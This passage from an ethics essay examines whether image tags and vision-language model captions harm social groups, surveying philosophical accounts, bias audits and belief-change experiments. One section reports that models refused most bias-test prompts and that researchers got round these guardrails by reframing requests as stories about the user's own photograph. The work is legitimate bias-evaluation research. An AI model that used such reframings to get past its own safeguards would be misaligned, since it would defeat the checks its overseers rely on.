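The fourth premise relies on the distinction between representational and allocational harm. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives an example that separates the two. A lender's program rates an applicant as a credit risk, but the lender approves her loan anyway. She has suffered no allocational harm, because she got the loan. But if the rating is wrong and makes her think less of herself, she may have suffered a representational harm.

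Katzman and colleagues hold that lowering a group's standing harms every member of it. If people come to regard wheelchair users as patients because of tags, even a wheelchair user who has never heard of image tagging is worse off. Katzman and colleagues treat it as a separate, individual harm when a system assigns someone to a social group without that person's involvement or consent.

Chien and Danks reject this way of defining the harm. They surveyed existing definitions and found that nearly all pointed to observable behaviour, such as stereotyping or demeaning language. They see such behaviour as only a sign of the harm, which they define as a change in how people think or feel about a group, including their own, that could leave some individual worse off. For example, the man in the clinic photograph might hear the tags, become more anxious about how others see him and consider fewer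 careers. Chien and Danks also warn against assuming that people accept whatever they are exposed to, since people reason critically and have their own experience.

Corvi and colleagues define representational harm as the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. A social hierarchy gives some people or groups more power, status or opportunities than others.

| Account | What the harm is | Who suffers it | Does it need a reader? |
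|---|---|---|---|
| Katzman and colleagues | Lower standing for a group | Every member of the group | Yes, because standing depends on people's beliefs and attitudes |
| Corvi and colleagues | Entrenchment of a harmful hierarchy | Groups, and individuals as members of them | Unclear |
| Chien and Danks | A change in thoughts or feelings that may lead to harm | Individuals | Yes |
| Whiteley | Attention that disrespects someone or leads to other harms | The person or group that receives the attention | Yes |

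Chien and Danks's account is easier to test, because psychologists already have questionnaires for many of the changes it describes. A group's standing is much harder to measure, and one badly tagged photograph on one phone surely doesn't affect it. But their account can also help explain how that standing falls. They point out that a slight drop in each person's willingness to apply for a job may not matter much on its own, yet could add up to a serious loss for the group. A group's standing might fall in the same way, through many small changes in what individuals think.

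If so, the fourth premise holds only when tags change many minds, or when the same disrespectful pattern of attention becomes common. Even then, not every loss is unjust. If an AI system's pictures of computer scientists included more women, men might become slightly less likely to picture themselves in the job. Chien and Danks think this can be permissible, because men were never entitled to an advantage that came from biased history.

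### Four objections

People understand a tag by the same conventions they use for other language, so they can take the tag "wheelchair" to imply that the wheelchair is worth noticing. The first objection is that a tagger can't imply anything because it has no intentions. Corvi and colleagues agree that AI systems lack intentions, but they reject theories on which an utterance means whatever its speaker intends. They place the meaning in uptake, the process by which a hearer works out what an utterance is for.

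People reading a tag as a judgement can't be all that makes it one, because people also see faces in clouds. Tags differ from clouds because companies build taggers to produce words that people will understand as descriptions, often by training them on captions whose writers chose what to mention. Still, nobody made a judgement about the particular photograph being tagged. Katzman and colleagues call tags "expressions" of what and who is important, which is too strong if an expression needs someone whose view it expresses. It is safer to say that tags work as judgements for the people who read them.

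Another objection is that readers discount automatic text. Someone who has often heard absurd descriptions of her photographs may treat every tag as a guess. If she also knows that the tags are in order of confidence, she has no reason to think that the first one is the most important. This objection weakens the second premise for well-informed readers.

Other readers may trust a machine too much. Chien and Danks argue that text from language models can seem neutral and objective because it usually appears without sources and doesn't show who chose the data and designed the system. Tags have no visible author either. Even when a reader doubts a tag, it can still affect her attention, because a reader who thinks "that probably isn't a wheelchair" is still thinking about a wheelchair. Whiteley cites the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre's observation that people who debunk a conspiracy theory have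 to mention it, which brings it to mind.

A third objection is that category lists make detectors selective too. A detector limited to COCO's categories would also leave out the wheelchair. This is correct, so selection alone can't distinguish tagging from object recognition. A category list can also treat groups unequally, for example if it includes Christian objects but not Jewish ones.

Readers draw different conclusions from a missing tag depending on what they think the list includes. If the tags for a picture of someone in a headscarf omit "headscarf", a reader who believes the list is complete will infer that nobody is wearing one. That is a factual mistake, and it could have serious consequences. A reader who believes the list contains only what is salient may infer that there is a headscarf but that it doesn't matter. Only this second inference involves a judgement about importance.

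A set of true tags can be misleading, even though the last objection, that a true tag can't wrong anyone, is convincing for many single tags. A wheelchair user looking for an accessible clinic, for example, may be glad to hear the word "wheelchair". But suppose an archive contains 100 photographs of women doctors and 100 of men doctors, each showing one person. A tagger returns "doctor" for 40 of the women and 80 of the men. Every tag is correct, so the tagger's precision is 100%. Someone who searches for "doctor" gets 120 photographs, 80 of which show men. The tagger's omissions make men seem to outnumber women two to one in an evenly divided archive.

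*Prejudice as the misattribution of salience* (Munton, 2021) argues that some prejudice consists entirely in how easily different pieces of information come to mind. Munton calls this ordering a salience structure, and counts a person as prejudiced against a group if the structure is "unduly organised" around that group, even if the information is accurate. Whiteley quotes Munton's example of film directors. If there are fewer books about Black directors, or only specialist bookshops sell them, people will find it easier to think of white directors.

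Munton's account doesn't imply that the tagger is prejudiced, because an archive isn't a mind. But someone who relies on the archive will find male doctors more easily than female ones, much as the bookshop's customers find white directors more easily. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* discusses how the same idea might apply to search engines.

None of this shows that a true tag can *wrong* someone. Whiteley follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in distinguishing harm that sets back someone's interests from harm that violates their rights. In the 2022 paper, Whiteley argues only that attention can harm people in the first sense, and leaves open whether it can also violate their rights. Katzman and colleagues' argument depends only on the first sense.

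### The same output, read and unread

Suppose the clinic tagger sends its four tags to a screen reader, which speaks them aloud to a blind patient, and to a program that deletes them immediately. The patient and the program receive the same words with the same omissions, but only the patient can form an impression of the people in the room.

Corvi and colleagues' account supports two different conclusions about the deleted copy. They write that a hierarchy becomes more entrenched at the moment a system generates its output, so the deleted tags could already have done harm. But they also write that the meaning of the output depends on a human hearer, and nobody read the deleted tags. The second view is more plausible, because if generating the words were enough to do harm, a company could multiply the harm by having a computer write and erase the same tags repeatedly.

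An insult in a private diary may be disrespectful even if nobody reads it, because it records its author's contempt. A tagger has no contempt to record, so its unread tags are not disrespectful in this way. People could still criticise the developer for building a careless system whose next customer might show the tags to the public. They would be criticising the risk the developer took, since the deleted tags lowered nobody's standing.

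Unread tags can do other kinds of harm. Suppose an insurer's program raises the premium of anyone whose photographs have the tag "wheelchair". Nobody reads the tag or thinks less of wheelchair users because of it, but the higher premium is an allocational harm. It would be just as unfair if the program used a detector's boxes instead of tags.

An object detector in a car normally sends its bounding boxes straight to the planner. Suppose the manufacturer also displays the boxes and their labels on the driver's screen. Most pedestrians appear as "person", but a woman crossing the road in a wheelchair appears only as "wheelchair". Unlike in the cars that Katzman and colleagues contrasted with tagging, the driver sees what has been detected, and after seeing these labels every day might come to think of some road users as people and others as equipment.

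Even if the task is still object recognition and the detector has found everything on its list, a detection can matter morally in the same way as a tag once somebody reads it. The risk is probably smaller, because the driver can look through the windscreen and see a woman, while the blind patient can't check the photograph. But omissions are more dangerous on the driver's screen, because a driver who trusts the detector to mark everyone may take a missing box to mean that nobody is there.

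| | A person reads it | Only a program uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Selected as important | Tags in alt text: the words and the omissions can both look like judgements | A driving model's list of critical objects: errors can lead to bad driving |
| Meant to be complete | Boxes on a driver's screen: the words can look like judgements, and omissions look like absences | Boxes that go to a planner: errors can cause physical injury |

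### What is left of the "unique" claim

Both thought experiments suggest that whether a person reads the output matters more than which task produced it. Headlines, captions, search results and object detectors that display their results also show people a selection, so image tagging isn't unique in this respect. Some tags go only to other programs, and those don't have this moral weight.

When tags are chosen for salience, a reader can take an omission as a sign that the missing thing didn't matter. She could hardly conclude that from a list she believed to be complete. Among the outputs in the table, Katzman and colleagues' concern therefore applies most to tags in alt text, especially since people who can't see a picture are least able to correct a bad impression of it.

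Katzman and colleagues say only that people "often" read tags, so they could accept most of these qualifications and drop the word "unique". Their concern would then apply to any output that people read as a guide to what matters in a picture. How serious the concern is depends on how unequally real systems describe social groups and whether readers' views change as a result.

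## How tags misrepresent social groups

Katzman and colleagues distinguish four kinds of representational harm that tags can cause: reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing social groups. In their view, all four help reproduce harmful social hierarchies by casting some groups as inferior to others. They don't claim the list is complete.

### Four kinds of harm

Reifying a social group means treating it as natural and fixed when its boundaries are conventional and disputed. A tagger that classifies every face as "man" or "woman" implies that there are only two genders and that appearance reveals which one a person has, so it reifies gender even if everyone in the pictures agrees with their tag. Religious clothing is a borderline case. "Headscarf" describes what the doctor in the clinic photograph is wearing, while "Muslim" is an inference about her religion based on it. "Hijab" falls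 in between, because it names a garment but also implies a religion, and some women cover their hair for other reasons, such as hair loss during chemotherapy.

Stereotypes are overgeneralised beliefs about a group that help to keep it in a lower position. A tagger may infer the group from the activity, as when a system tags a woman on a snowboard as a man. It may also infer another trait, such as a person's job, from a feature that is common in the group, as when long hair makes the tag "nurse" more likely for a woman doctor. It is hard to tell whether a single "nurse" tag on a woman doctor reflects a stereotype, because scrubs and a stethoscope fit both jobs. If the tagger tags male doctors as nurses just as often, it is bad at telling the jobs apart but isn't stereotyping women.

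A tag demeans a social group when it suggests that the group's members deserve less respect. Racial slurs do this in any picture. Other words do it only with certain pictures. Google Photos, for example, tagged two Black people as "gorillas" in 2015, and a tagger might label a religious group's wedding clothes a "costume". "Beautiful" is a less clear case because most people would take it as a compliment, but a tagger that applies it less often to one racial group implies that the group deserves less esteem.

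A tagger erases a social group when it fails to recognise the group's members or things closely tied to the group's identity. For example, it might not return "person" for people in hijabs. It can also erase a group by being vague, for instance if it names dishes from rich countries individually but tags dishes from poor ones only as "food". The clinic tagger has no tag for headscarves, which may or may not count as erasure. The gap is harder to excuse if the tagger has tags such as "necktie" and "baseball cap" than if it has no clothing tags at all and so treats everyone alike.

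These categories overlap. Wang and colleagues count failing to mention someone as demeaning, because it dehumanises that person, although it also resembles erasure. Remedies can also conflict, since removing all gender tags would avoid reifying gender but could erase women.

### When a tag overrides how people identify themselves

Suppose a tagger returns "man" for the third person in the clinic photograph, who is non-binary. Nobody asked this person how they identify, and they may never learn of the tag. Katzman and colleagues call this denying people the ability to self-identify, and they class it as an individual harm rather than one of the four representational harms. Wang and colleagues, who worked from an earlier version of the classification, count it as a fifth representational harm.

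The objection holds even when the tag is correct. A trans woman may have told her friends but not her employer that she is trans, and she could lose her job if a tag revealed it. Katzman and colleagues list surveillance and violence among the other dangers of making someone's group membership more visible. The practice can also cause any of the four group harms if it is repeated often enough. For example, if a category list has no tag for non-binary people, the tagger misclassifies each of them and erases the group.

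The objection is weaker when people have used the word to describe themselves. If someone captions her own photograph "a Deaf woman at work", a tagger that reuses "Deaf" and "woman" follows her description, though she might still object to seeing those tags in a stranger's search results.

### Errors and harms

A wrong tag doesn't necessarily harm a group, and a harmful tag may be correct.

| | Harmful to a group | Harmless |
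|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "nurse" for women doctors | "clock" for a door handle |
| Right | Tags that name men's professions and women's looks | "laptop" for a laptop |

A tagger's precision falls by the same amount whether it mistakes a doctor for a nurse or a door handle for a clock. Harmful tags don't lower it at all if they are correct. If a tagger returns "brown hair" for a woman politician and "official" for a man, both tags may be true, but Katzman and colleagues object to the pattern, which suggests that professions are especially important for men and appearance for women.

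The table doesn't cover tags that an image can't confirm, such as "intelligence" for a portrait, or tags that are missing, such as "person". Researchers have found both in audits, in which they run a set of images through a system and compare its output for different groups.

### Portraits of politicians

In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues ran the official portraits of members of the US Congress through Google Cloud Vision. Everyone in these portraits has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera, usually in front of a plain background. The researchers sorted the labels by hand into categories and adjusted the results for age, race and party. They also collected 198,170 images that the same politicians had posted on Twitter.

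To find out whether Google's labels were correct, the researchers paid people to check 9,250 of the Twitter images. At least three people coded each image, choosing from a set of labels that included decoys from other images. The coders mostly accepted Google's labels and rejected the decoys.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for physical traits and body, per portrait | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Labels for occupation, per portrait | 3.0 | 4.7 |
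| Portraits labelled "smile" | more than 90% | less than 25% |
| Portraits with a smile, by the researchers' count | 91% | 86% |
| Portraits in which Google's detector found the person | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| Twitter images in which it found the women or men that people saw | 25.8% | 45.3% |

Google's labels were mostly correct but unequal. It labeled some of the women "girl" and some of the men "gentleman". The only occupation it assigned more often to women was "television presenter", while it assigned "spokesperson" and "military officer" more often to men.

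Part of the gap in physical labels could reflect real differences between the portraits, because the adjustments didn't account for what each portrait showed. For example, no congressman had long hair. But the researchers found that women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have any visible hair, and Google still applied "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and very few men.

Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers had similar biases. Amazon labelled some of the women "teen" or "kid", although nobody in the portraits was under 34. Microsoft tagged some women's portraits "cake" and "kitchen" when they contained neither, so those tags belong in the table's wrong and harmful cell. Schwemmer and colleagues found no substantial differences by race in the types of label Google assigned, but they compared only white and non-white politicians.

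Such labels can also mislead researchers who rely on them. About 5% of the images that congresswomen tweeted had the label "girl", compared with 1.5% of those that congressmen tweeted. Google also applied "girl" to portraits of adult congresswomen, so some of the women's images may have shown the politicians themselves. A researcher who assumed that the label meant a child could therefore overestimate how many pictures of children the women posted.

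Google has since removed gender labels from the service and replaced its labelling model, so these figures may not describe the current version.

### Six taggers and the same 597 faces

The Chicago Face Database contains portraits of 290 men and 307 women, all wearing the same grey T-shirt. Psychologists built it for research on stereotypes and prejudice, and its uniformity makes it useful for testing taggers. In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) ran the portraits through six commercial tagging services. They counted a portrait as tagged "man" if its tags included more masculine words than feminine ones, and as tagged "woman" if they included more feminine words.

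| Service | Tagged as a man | Tagged as a woman | No gender | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 67 | 329 | 201 | 23% | 87% |
| Clarifai | 359 | 128 | 110 | 100% | 41% |
| Google | 148 | 10 | 439 | 50% | 3% |
| Imagga | 465 | 1 | 131 | 98% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | 434 | 13 | 150 | 98% | 4% |
| IBM Watson | 141 | 127 | 329 | 41% | 40% |

Imagga tagged 465 people as men and one as a woman. That one "woman" tag was correct, so Imagga's precision for women was 100%. Clarifai and Watson had the most balanced results overall, but both were less likely to use gender tags correctly for Black people than for Asian people.

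Clarifai applied at least one attractiveness tag to 72% of the portraits, and Imagga to 98%. Both used more of these tags for women. Clarifai applied "pretty", "sexy", "cute" and "attractive" only to women, and it used fewer attractiveness tags for Black people than for any other group. It applied "intelligence" to 55 people, 53 of them men.

*Person, Human, Neither* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2021) tested whether six services recognised that the same portraits showed human beings. Amazon and Microsoft tagged every portrait "person". Google gave 492 of the 597 portraits no tag for a human being, such as "person" or "human", but it tagged 482 of those "face".

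Barlas and colleagues describe leaving out the human tag as potentially dehumanising. Google left it out for 289 of the 307 women (94%) and 203 of the 290 men (70%). If an archive relied on these tags, a search for people would return 87 men and 18 women from a nearly balanced collection. The tag may be missing because it is obvious, just as people don't mention that a banana is yellow, and a reader who gets the tags "face", "chin" and "forehead" would still understand that the image shows a person. But this doesn't explain why Google omitted the tag more often for women.

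Barlas and colleagues also report that Black women had the highest error rates. Five of the eight portraits for which Imagga returned no human tag were of Black women. Google, however, returned no human tag more often for white women (96%) than for Black women (88%). For men and women together, its rates were 81% for Black people and 82% for white people.

*Social B(eye)as* collected descriptions of the same images from six automated taggers and from paid workers in two English-speaking regions. Only the workers produced explicitly offensive descriptions.

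### What captions mention

Wang and colleagues measured harms in the output of VinVL, then among the best captioning systems. They used 17,360 COCO photographs in which annotators had already labelled the objects and, in many of them, the apparent gender and skin tone of the largest person.

One of their tests examined whether captions mention the same object equally often for men and women. A simple count would be unfair, because a tie might be larger or more central in pictures of men. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. For ties, the model is:

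ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + effects of the objects' sizes and positions + *c* × gender

Here *p* is the probability that the caption mentions the tie, and gender is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If *c* is zero, gender makes no difference. Suppose *c* is −0.8 and captions mention a man's tie 40% of the time. They would then mention a woman's tie of the same size, in the same place, only 23% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

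The researchers considered the 500 most common types of object and fitted each model up to 1,000 times, using a different random 70% of the relevant pictures each time. They kept an object only if the 95% confidence interval for *c* excluded zero, which left 23 objects for gender and 20 for skin tone. Captions were significantly less likely to mention a tie in the picture if the largest person was a woman, and less likely to mention a dress if that person was a man.

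The tie result fits a stereotype about who wears business clothes. The dress result is weaker evidence. In some pictures of men, someone in the background was wearing the dress, and Wang and colleagues think it was perhaps correct to leave it out of the captions. The regression controlled for the dress's size and position but not for who was wearing it.

Testing many objects can also produce false positives. If the researchers had tested all 500 objects and there were no real differences, about 25 would have passed by chance. That number would be lower if they had to skip objects that captions almost always or almost never mentioned, but totals of 23 and 20 still aren't strong evidence of widespread bias.

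Wang and colleagues also checked whether captions mentioned people at all, using only pictures in which a person filled more than 10% of the image. The system's captions left out people with darker skin slightly more often than people with lighter skin, by 1.13 ± 1.57 percentage points. This interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a gap of two points. In captions written by people, the difference was only 0.03 ± 0.69 points. The researchers suggest that the system may be amplifying a bias, but the two intervals overlap so much that this remains a guess.

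Their largest figure needs the most care. They found that 65% of VinVL's captions contained at least one word that might be the result of a stereotype. A program flagged a word for any of three reasons:

- It named something that a picture can't show, such as a mood (23% of cases).
- It was more specific than the annotators' label, like "apple" for something labelled "fruit" (9%).
- It named something that the annotators hadn't labelled (68%).

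The 65% is an upper bound because many flagged words were harmless or correct. If annotators forgot to label a lamp, a caption that mentioned the lamp counted as wrong. The program's dictionary treated "street" as a kind of "road", so "street" could count as too specific. Many real errors also have nothing to do with social groups. The researchers therefore kept only flagged words that were associated closely enough with one group, since a caption that wrongly mentions a baby is more likely to reflect a stereotype than one that wrongly mentions an apple. They then ranked these words by how often captions included them wrongly, so that people could review systematic errors first.

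They estimated that far fewer captions used words known to be demeaning: none of VinVL's COCO captions and 58 of the human ones. They also looked for a few specific insults, such as calling Black men "boys" or women "girls", and found them in 27 of VinVL's captions and 178 of the human ones. The comparison somewhat favors VinVL, because each photograph had five human captions and only one from VinVL. Wang and colleagues think VinVL used fewer demeaning words mainly because its captions were less varied.

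### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, rarely make the mistakes of the 2019 taggers. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) reports that the models it tested matched human labels of apparent gender at least 95% of the time. That largely solves the problem of tagging women as men, but a model that accurately assigns a gender to everyone may more convincingly make gender seem like a fixed, objective trait.

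Villalba-Oses, Muñoz-Garcia and Consuegra-Ayala tested three assistants in *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*. Grok had the lowest error rate, but it consistently assigned a gender even when the picture was ambiguous. Copilot more often used neutral words.

The gap between men and women has also nearly disappeared from captions, at least by one measure. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six open models on 2,130 COCO photographs, half of men and half of women. They counted a caption as wrong if it named the wrong gender or both genders. In another test, they gave the models images of a professional with someone else, such as a doctor with a patient, and had them continue "The doctor and" with "his" or "her". The table gives the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage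 points, for four of the models. A negative number means a higher error rate for women.

| Model | Captions | "His" or "her" |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.1 | −45.4 |
| Idefics3 | −1.7 | −8.1 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.1 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.2 | 3.6 |

MiniCPM and Phi would look almost perfectly fair on a test of captions alone. Captions without gendered words counted as correct, so a model could also do well by writing "person". Xiang and colleagues warn against judging a model from a single dataset or task.

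They also found that a few examples in the prompt could reverse a bias. In a version of the pronoun test about professionals and their equipment, MiniCPM's gap was −27.5 points without examples and 27.2 points after eight examples that all showed women. Examples also shifted the gender errors in captions, though by less, and the usual scores for caption quality hardly changed.

Many models now refuse to guess things about people, which makes older tests for bias unreliable. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried prompts from four existing tests, including questions such as whether someone is a chief executive or a secretary. Depending on the test, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%.

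The researchers therefore attached a portrait as if it were the user's own photograph and asked for a story about an imaginary person, and no model refused. The characters were more often mechanics when the portrait showed a man and nurses when it showed a woman. "Health worker" appeared more often for Black users and "lawyer" for white users. On a scale from 0 to 100 for gender differences in the characters' jobs and personalities, GPT-5 scored 14.5 and the open model InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.0. LLaVA-1.6-34B, an older open model, scored 24.4, so newer models weren't always less biased. The scores somewhat overstate bias, because even two random sets of stories would differ a little.

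This method shows that a model can refuse to guess someone's job and still use that person's appearance in an unrelated task. It doesn't measure how a model describes the person in a picture.

Disability has had less attention than gender and race. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) asked 15 models to describe 200 artificial but realistic pictures of people. They then repeated the request nine times per picture, each time adding that the person might have a particular kind of disability. In one example, the description mentioned someone working at a tidy desk when the prompt didn't mention a disability. When the prompt mentioned a mental health condition, the description of the same picture included a "withdrawn and tense" person and dim lighting that might "reflect emotional strain".

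Another language model judged each pair of descriptions. It found unsupported inferences in 94% of pairs for Gemma-3-4B, 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o wholly or partly avoided giving a description in 42% of cases. The judge found outright stereotypes in less than 1% of pairs for seven of the 15 models and in about 10% for the worst. The prompts invited the models to consider a disability that the pictures didn't show, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models would describe the man in the clinic photograph, whose wheelchair is visible.

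These audits suggest that crude errors have become rarer, while some biases now appear mainly in indirect tasks or after a hint in the prompt. They didn't test the same systems or pictures as the 2019 and 2020 audits, so nobody can calculate how much bias has declined. They also don't cover models released in the second half of 2026.

### Five ways of measuring

Katzman and colleagues sort the methods for measuring unfairness in tags into five approaches. The "smile" labels on the politicians' portraits can illustrate all five, although Schwemmer and colleagues advise against relying on that label because people disagree about what counts as a smile.

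| Approach | What researchers check | What it would find for "smile" |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Whether tags, images or pairings that they consider unacceptable occur | Nothing, unless "smile" is on their list |
| Distribution | How often each group gets a tag | More than 90% of women and less than 25% of men |
| Performance | How accurate a tag is for each group | Google missed at least 70% of the smiling men |
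| Perturbation | Whether a tag changes when they alter one aspect of an image | Whether the same expression gets "smile" on a man's face and a woman's |
| Internals | Which parts of an image, or which numbers inside the model, affect a tag | Whether long hair raises the score for "smile" |

The incidence approach requires someone to think of the bad tags in advance, and a tagger can pass such a test while treating groups very unequally. The distribution approach can find inequalities that nobody predicted, but it can't show whether they come from a biased tagger or from real differences between the pictures. The performance approach can show this if the ground truth is reliable, but it would miss the inequality if a tagger gave every woman a correct tag for her hair and every man a correct tag for his job.

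Changing one part of an image at a time helps to identify what causes bias. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), researchers changed only the face in real photographs, leaving the clothes and background the same. Five models still treated demographic groups differently, but the direction and size of the differences varied with the task. Editing a face can also introduce unintended changes, so this method doesn't isolate a single cause perfectly.

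Looking inside a model can reveal a bad reason for a tag. In one of Katzman and colleagues' examples, a saliency map shows that a tagger relied on a truck when it wrongly returned "man". But a model may encode gender internally without using it for a particular tag, so finding it there doesn't prove that it affected the tag.

None of these approaches identifies a kind of harm by itself, because the kind of harm depends on what the words mean and how people have used them against a group. The same calculation can find a difference in distribution that is stereotyping if men get more tags for professions, demeaning if white people get "beautiful" more often, or erasing if only some countries' dishes get their own names. The difference reifies gender if short-haired people get "man" and long-haired people get "woman".

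The same harm can also be measured with all five approaches. Researchers could look for stereotyping by searching for tags like "girly", comparing how often men and women get tags for professions, measuring the accuracy of "doctor" for each gender, swapping the people in similar photographs of chief executives, or checking for trucks in saliency maps. Katzman and colleagues give an example for each of the 20 combinations of approach and harm. They recommend using several approaches and stating which harm each test is meant to measure.

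The large gap between women and men for the tag "smile" could harm women by presenting them as pleasant rather than authoritative, or men by making them seem cold. Deciding between these requires an argument about how people see politicians, because the numbers measure only the gap.

Most of these tests also require someone to sort people into groups first, which risks making the groups seem more fixed and natural than they are. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in web images that developers use to train AI models. With these labels, they showed that the data disproportionately linked men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, with crime. They could also predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and an image generator from how often words and genders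 appeared together in the data.

But when two people labelled a sample of the same images, their agreement on race was only 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The software's agreement with them was about the same, at 0.64. The researchers conclude that perceived race is substantially subjective, and restrict access to the labels.

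## Whether biased labels and images change what people think

Audits have found that taggers describe men and women differently, but they don't prove the moral argument's assumption that readers then come to see men and women differently. To test that assumption, researchers would have to randomly show people either skewed or mistaken output or a fair version. For the assumption to hold, the two groups would then have to differ in what they believe or feel about a social group, or in how they treat its members. The difference would also have to last, since a change of mind that fades within hours hardly lowers anyone's standing. Most of the relevant experiments used image search results, not tags.

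### Search results and beliefs about jobs

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, what percentage of workers in various jobs were women. To disguise the purpose, they also asked about each job's prestige, growth and usual education. Two weeks later, the same people saw image results for the same jobs, in which the researchers had altered the proportion of women. They picked a picture for an imaginary business presentation and then immediately gave a new estimate. This formula fitted their answers best:

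new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × earlier estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the results

For someone who had first estimated 30%, the formula predicts 32% after a page with 10% women and 38% after a page with 90% women. Kay and colleagues summarise the effect as a shift of about 7%, a figure later papers repeat, which is the difference in percentage points between seeing only men and seeing only women. Google's real results at the time were much less skewed. For a job in which half the workers were women, they showed about 45% women, which by the formula would lower an estimate by only a third of a percentage point.

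Search results have far more influence when people know nothing about a job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, chose four jobs few Americans have heard of, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Their 130 participants first said whether a peruker was more likely to be a man or a woman, and most said a man. They then saw a page of image results in which either 90% or 50% of the people were men. Afterwards, 31% of answers were "a woman" for jobs with mostly male results, compared with 58% for jobs with balanced results.

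Participants also chose between a man and a woman for each job after seeing a photograph of each. They were about 24 percentage points more likely to choose the woman if they had seen balanced results. In a later experiment with 128 people, seeing results with 70% women instead of 10% made participants 33 points more likely to choose the woman.

These effects look much larger than the earlier ones, partly because the questions had only two possible answers. A small rise in someone's estimate of the share of women, from 48% to 52%, would change her answer from "a man" to "a woman". The applicants also had no qualifications to compare. Participants answered the same questions shortly before and after seeing the results, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The experiments still show that skewed pictures can create a belief when people have little other information.

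Politics may fall between these two cases, because most voters have only a vague idea of who sits in parliament. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation in Cross-National Political Google Searches*, ran two experiments with 1,388 people in total. Heavily skewed image results led participants to underestimate the share of women or nonwhite politicians by roughly 10 percentage points. People with lower estimates also gave candidates from these groups a worse chance of winning and felt that their own voices mattered less. However, the researchers had made the results more extreme than those they found in their audits of Google, where women's share of the people in image results was on average close to their share of seats.

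Skewed search results can also affect how people feel about a job. *An Image of Society* (2021) varied the proportions of women and people of colour in results for common occupations. Both proportions, along with viewers' own race and gender, influenced their impressions of a job and whether they felt they would belong in it.

### Pictures compared with text

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested whether pictures influence people more than words do. They recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, of whom 423 finished the task. One group looked up 22 occupations in Google Images and uploaded a picture for each, another did the same with written descriptions from Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with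 an occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male.

The researchers measured how far each occupation's ratings were from zero in either direction. Ratings were 0.06 more gendered in the image group than in either of the others, while the text and control groups differed by only 0.001. Some occupations showed much larger effects, such as "model", whose average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

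Part of the explanation is that a photograph of a doctor usually reveals the doctor's gender, while a news article can leave it out. The pictures people uploaded were more gendered than the texts by 0.42 on a similar scale. Even among participants whose uploads indicated a gender, those with pictures gave more gendered ratings (0.41) than those with text (0.35). This comparison is weaker evidence because participants chose what to upload.

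Words may still have an effect, because the statistical test could rule out only an effect of text larger than about 0.11, nearly twice the effect of the images. The texts were also news descriptions, which are very different from tags that describe one person as "official" and another as "brown hair".

Guilbeault and colleagues also measured implicit bias with a sorting task. People who more readily connect men with science and women with the liberal arts sort words faster when the task pairs them that way. The image group's score was 0.11 higher than the control group's, and it was still significantly higher three days later. None of the other experiments looked for an effect after a delay. Psychologists disagree about how reliable the sorting task is, and the researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive. The experiment replicated an earlier one of theirs that had a nearly identical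 design but no control group.

Pictures can affect how people judge others who don't appear in them. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people who had seen AI-generated faces rated real candidates lower than people who hadn't. Raters had given the generated faces 5.75 for attractiveness on a seven-point scale and the real ones 2.99, so the real candidates probably seemed less attractive by comparison. This result is about individuals' looks and doesn't show that images change beliefs about a social group.

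### Mistakes that feel harmful without changing beliefs

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) report the experiments most directly relevant to mistaken labels in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*. They distinguish pragmatic harm, which is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards a group, from experiential harm, which is a bad feeling that people report, such as shame or irritation.

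Being insulted by biased results is separate from being influenced by them. A woman who searches her phone for "oven" and gets portraits of her female friends may feel insulted, even if neither she nor anyone else thinks differently about women afterwards. A man may look at a page of male wigmakers and conclude that wigmaking is men's work without feeling anything. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice gender bias in image results, so asking people whether results upset them could miss some of the people they influence.

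Before running their experiments, Wang and colleagues asked 80 Americans which of the 80 COCO object categories they associated with a gender, with about 20 people judging each object. Only 13 objects, including handbags for women and trucks for men, were considered stereotypical by more than half of the people who judged them. Nobody associated keyboards with either gender, although earlier research had treated the false detection of keyboards in pictures of men as a sign of stereotyping.

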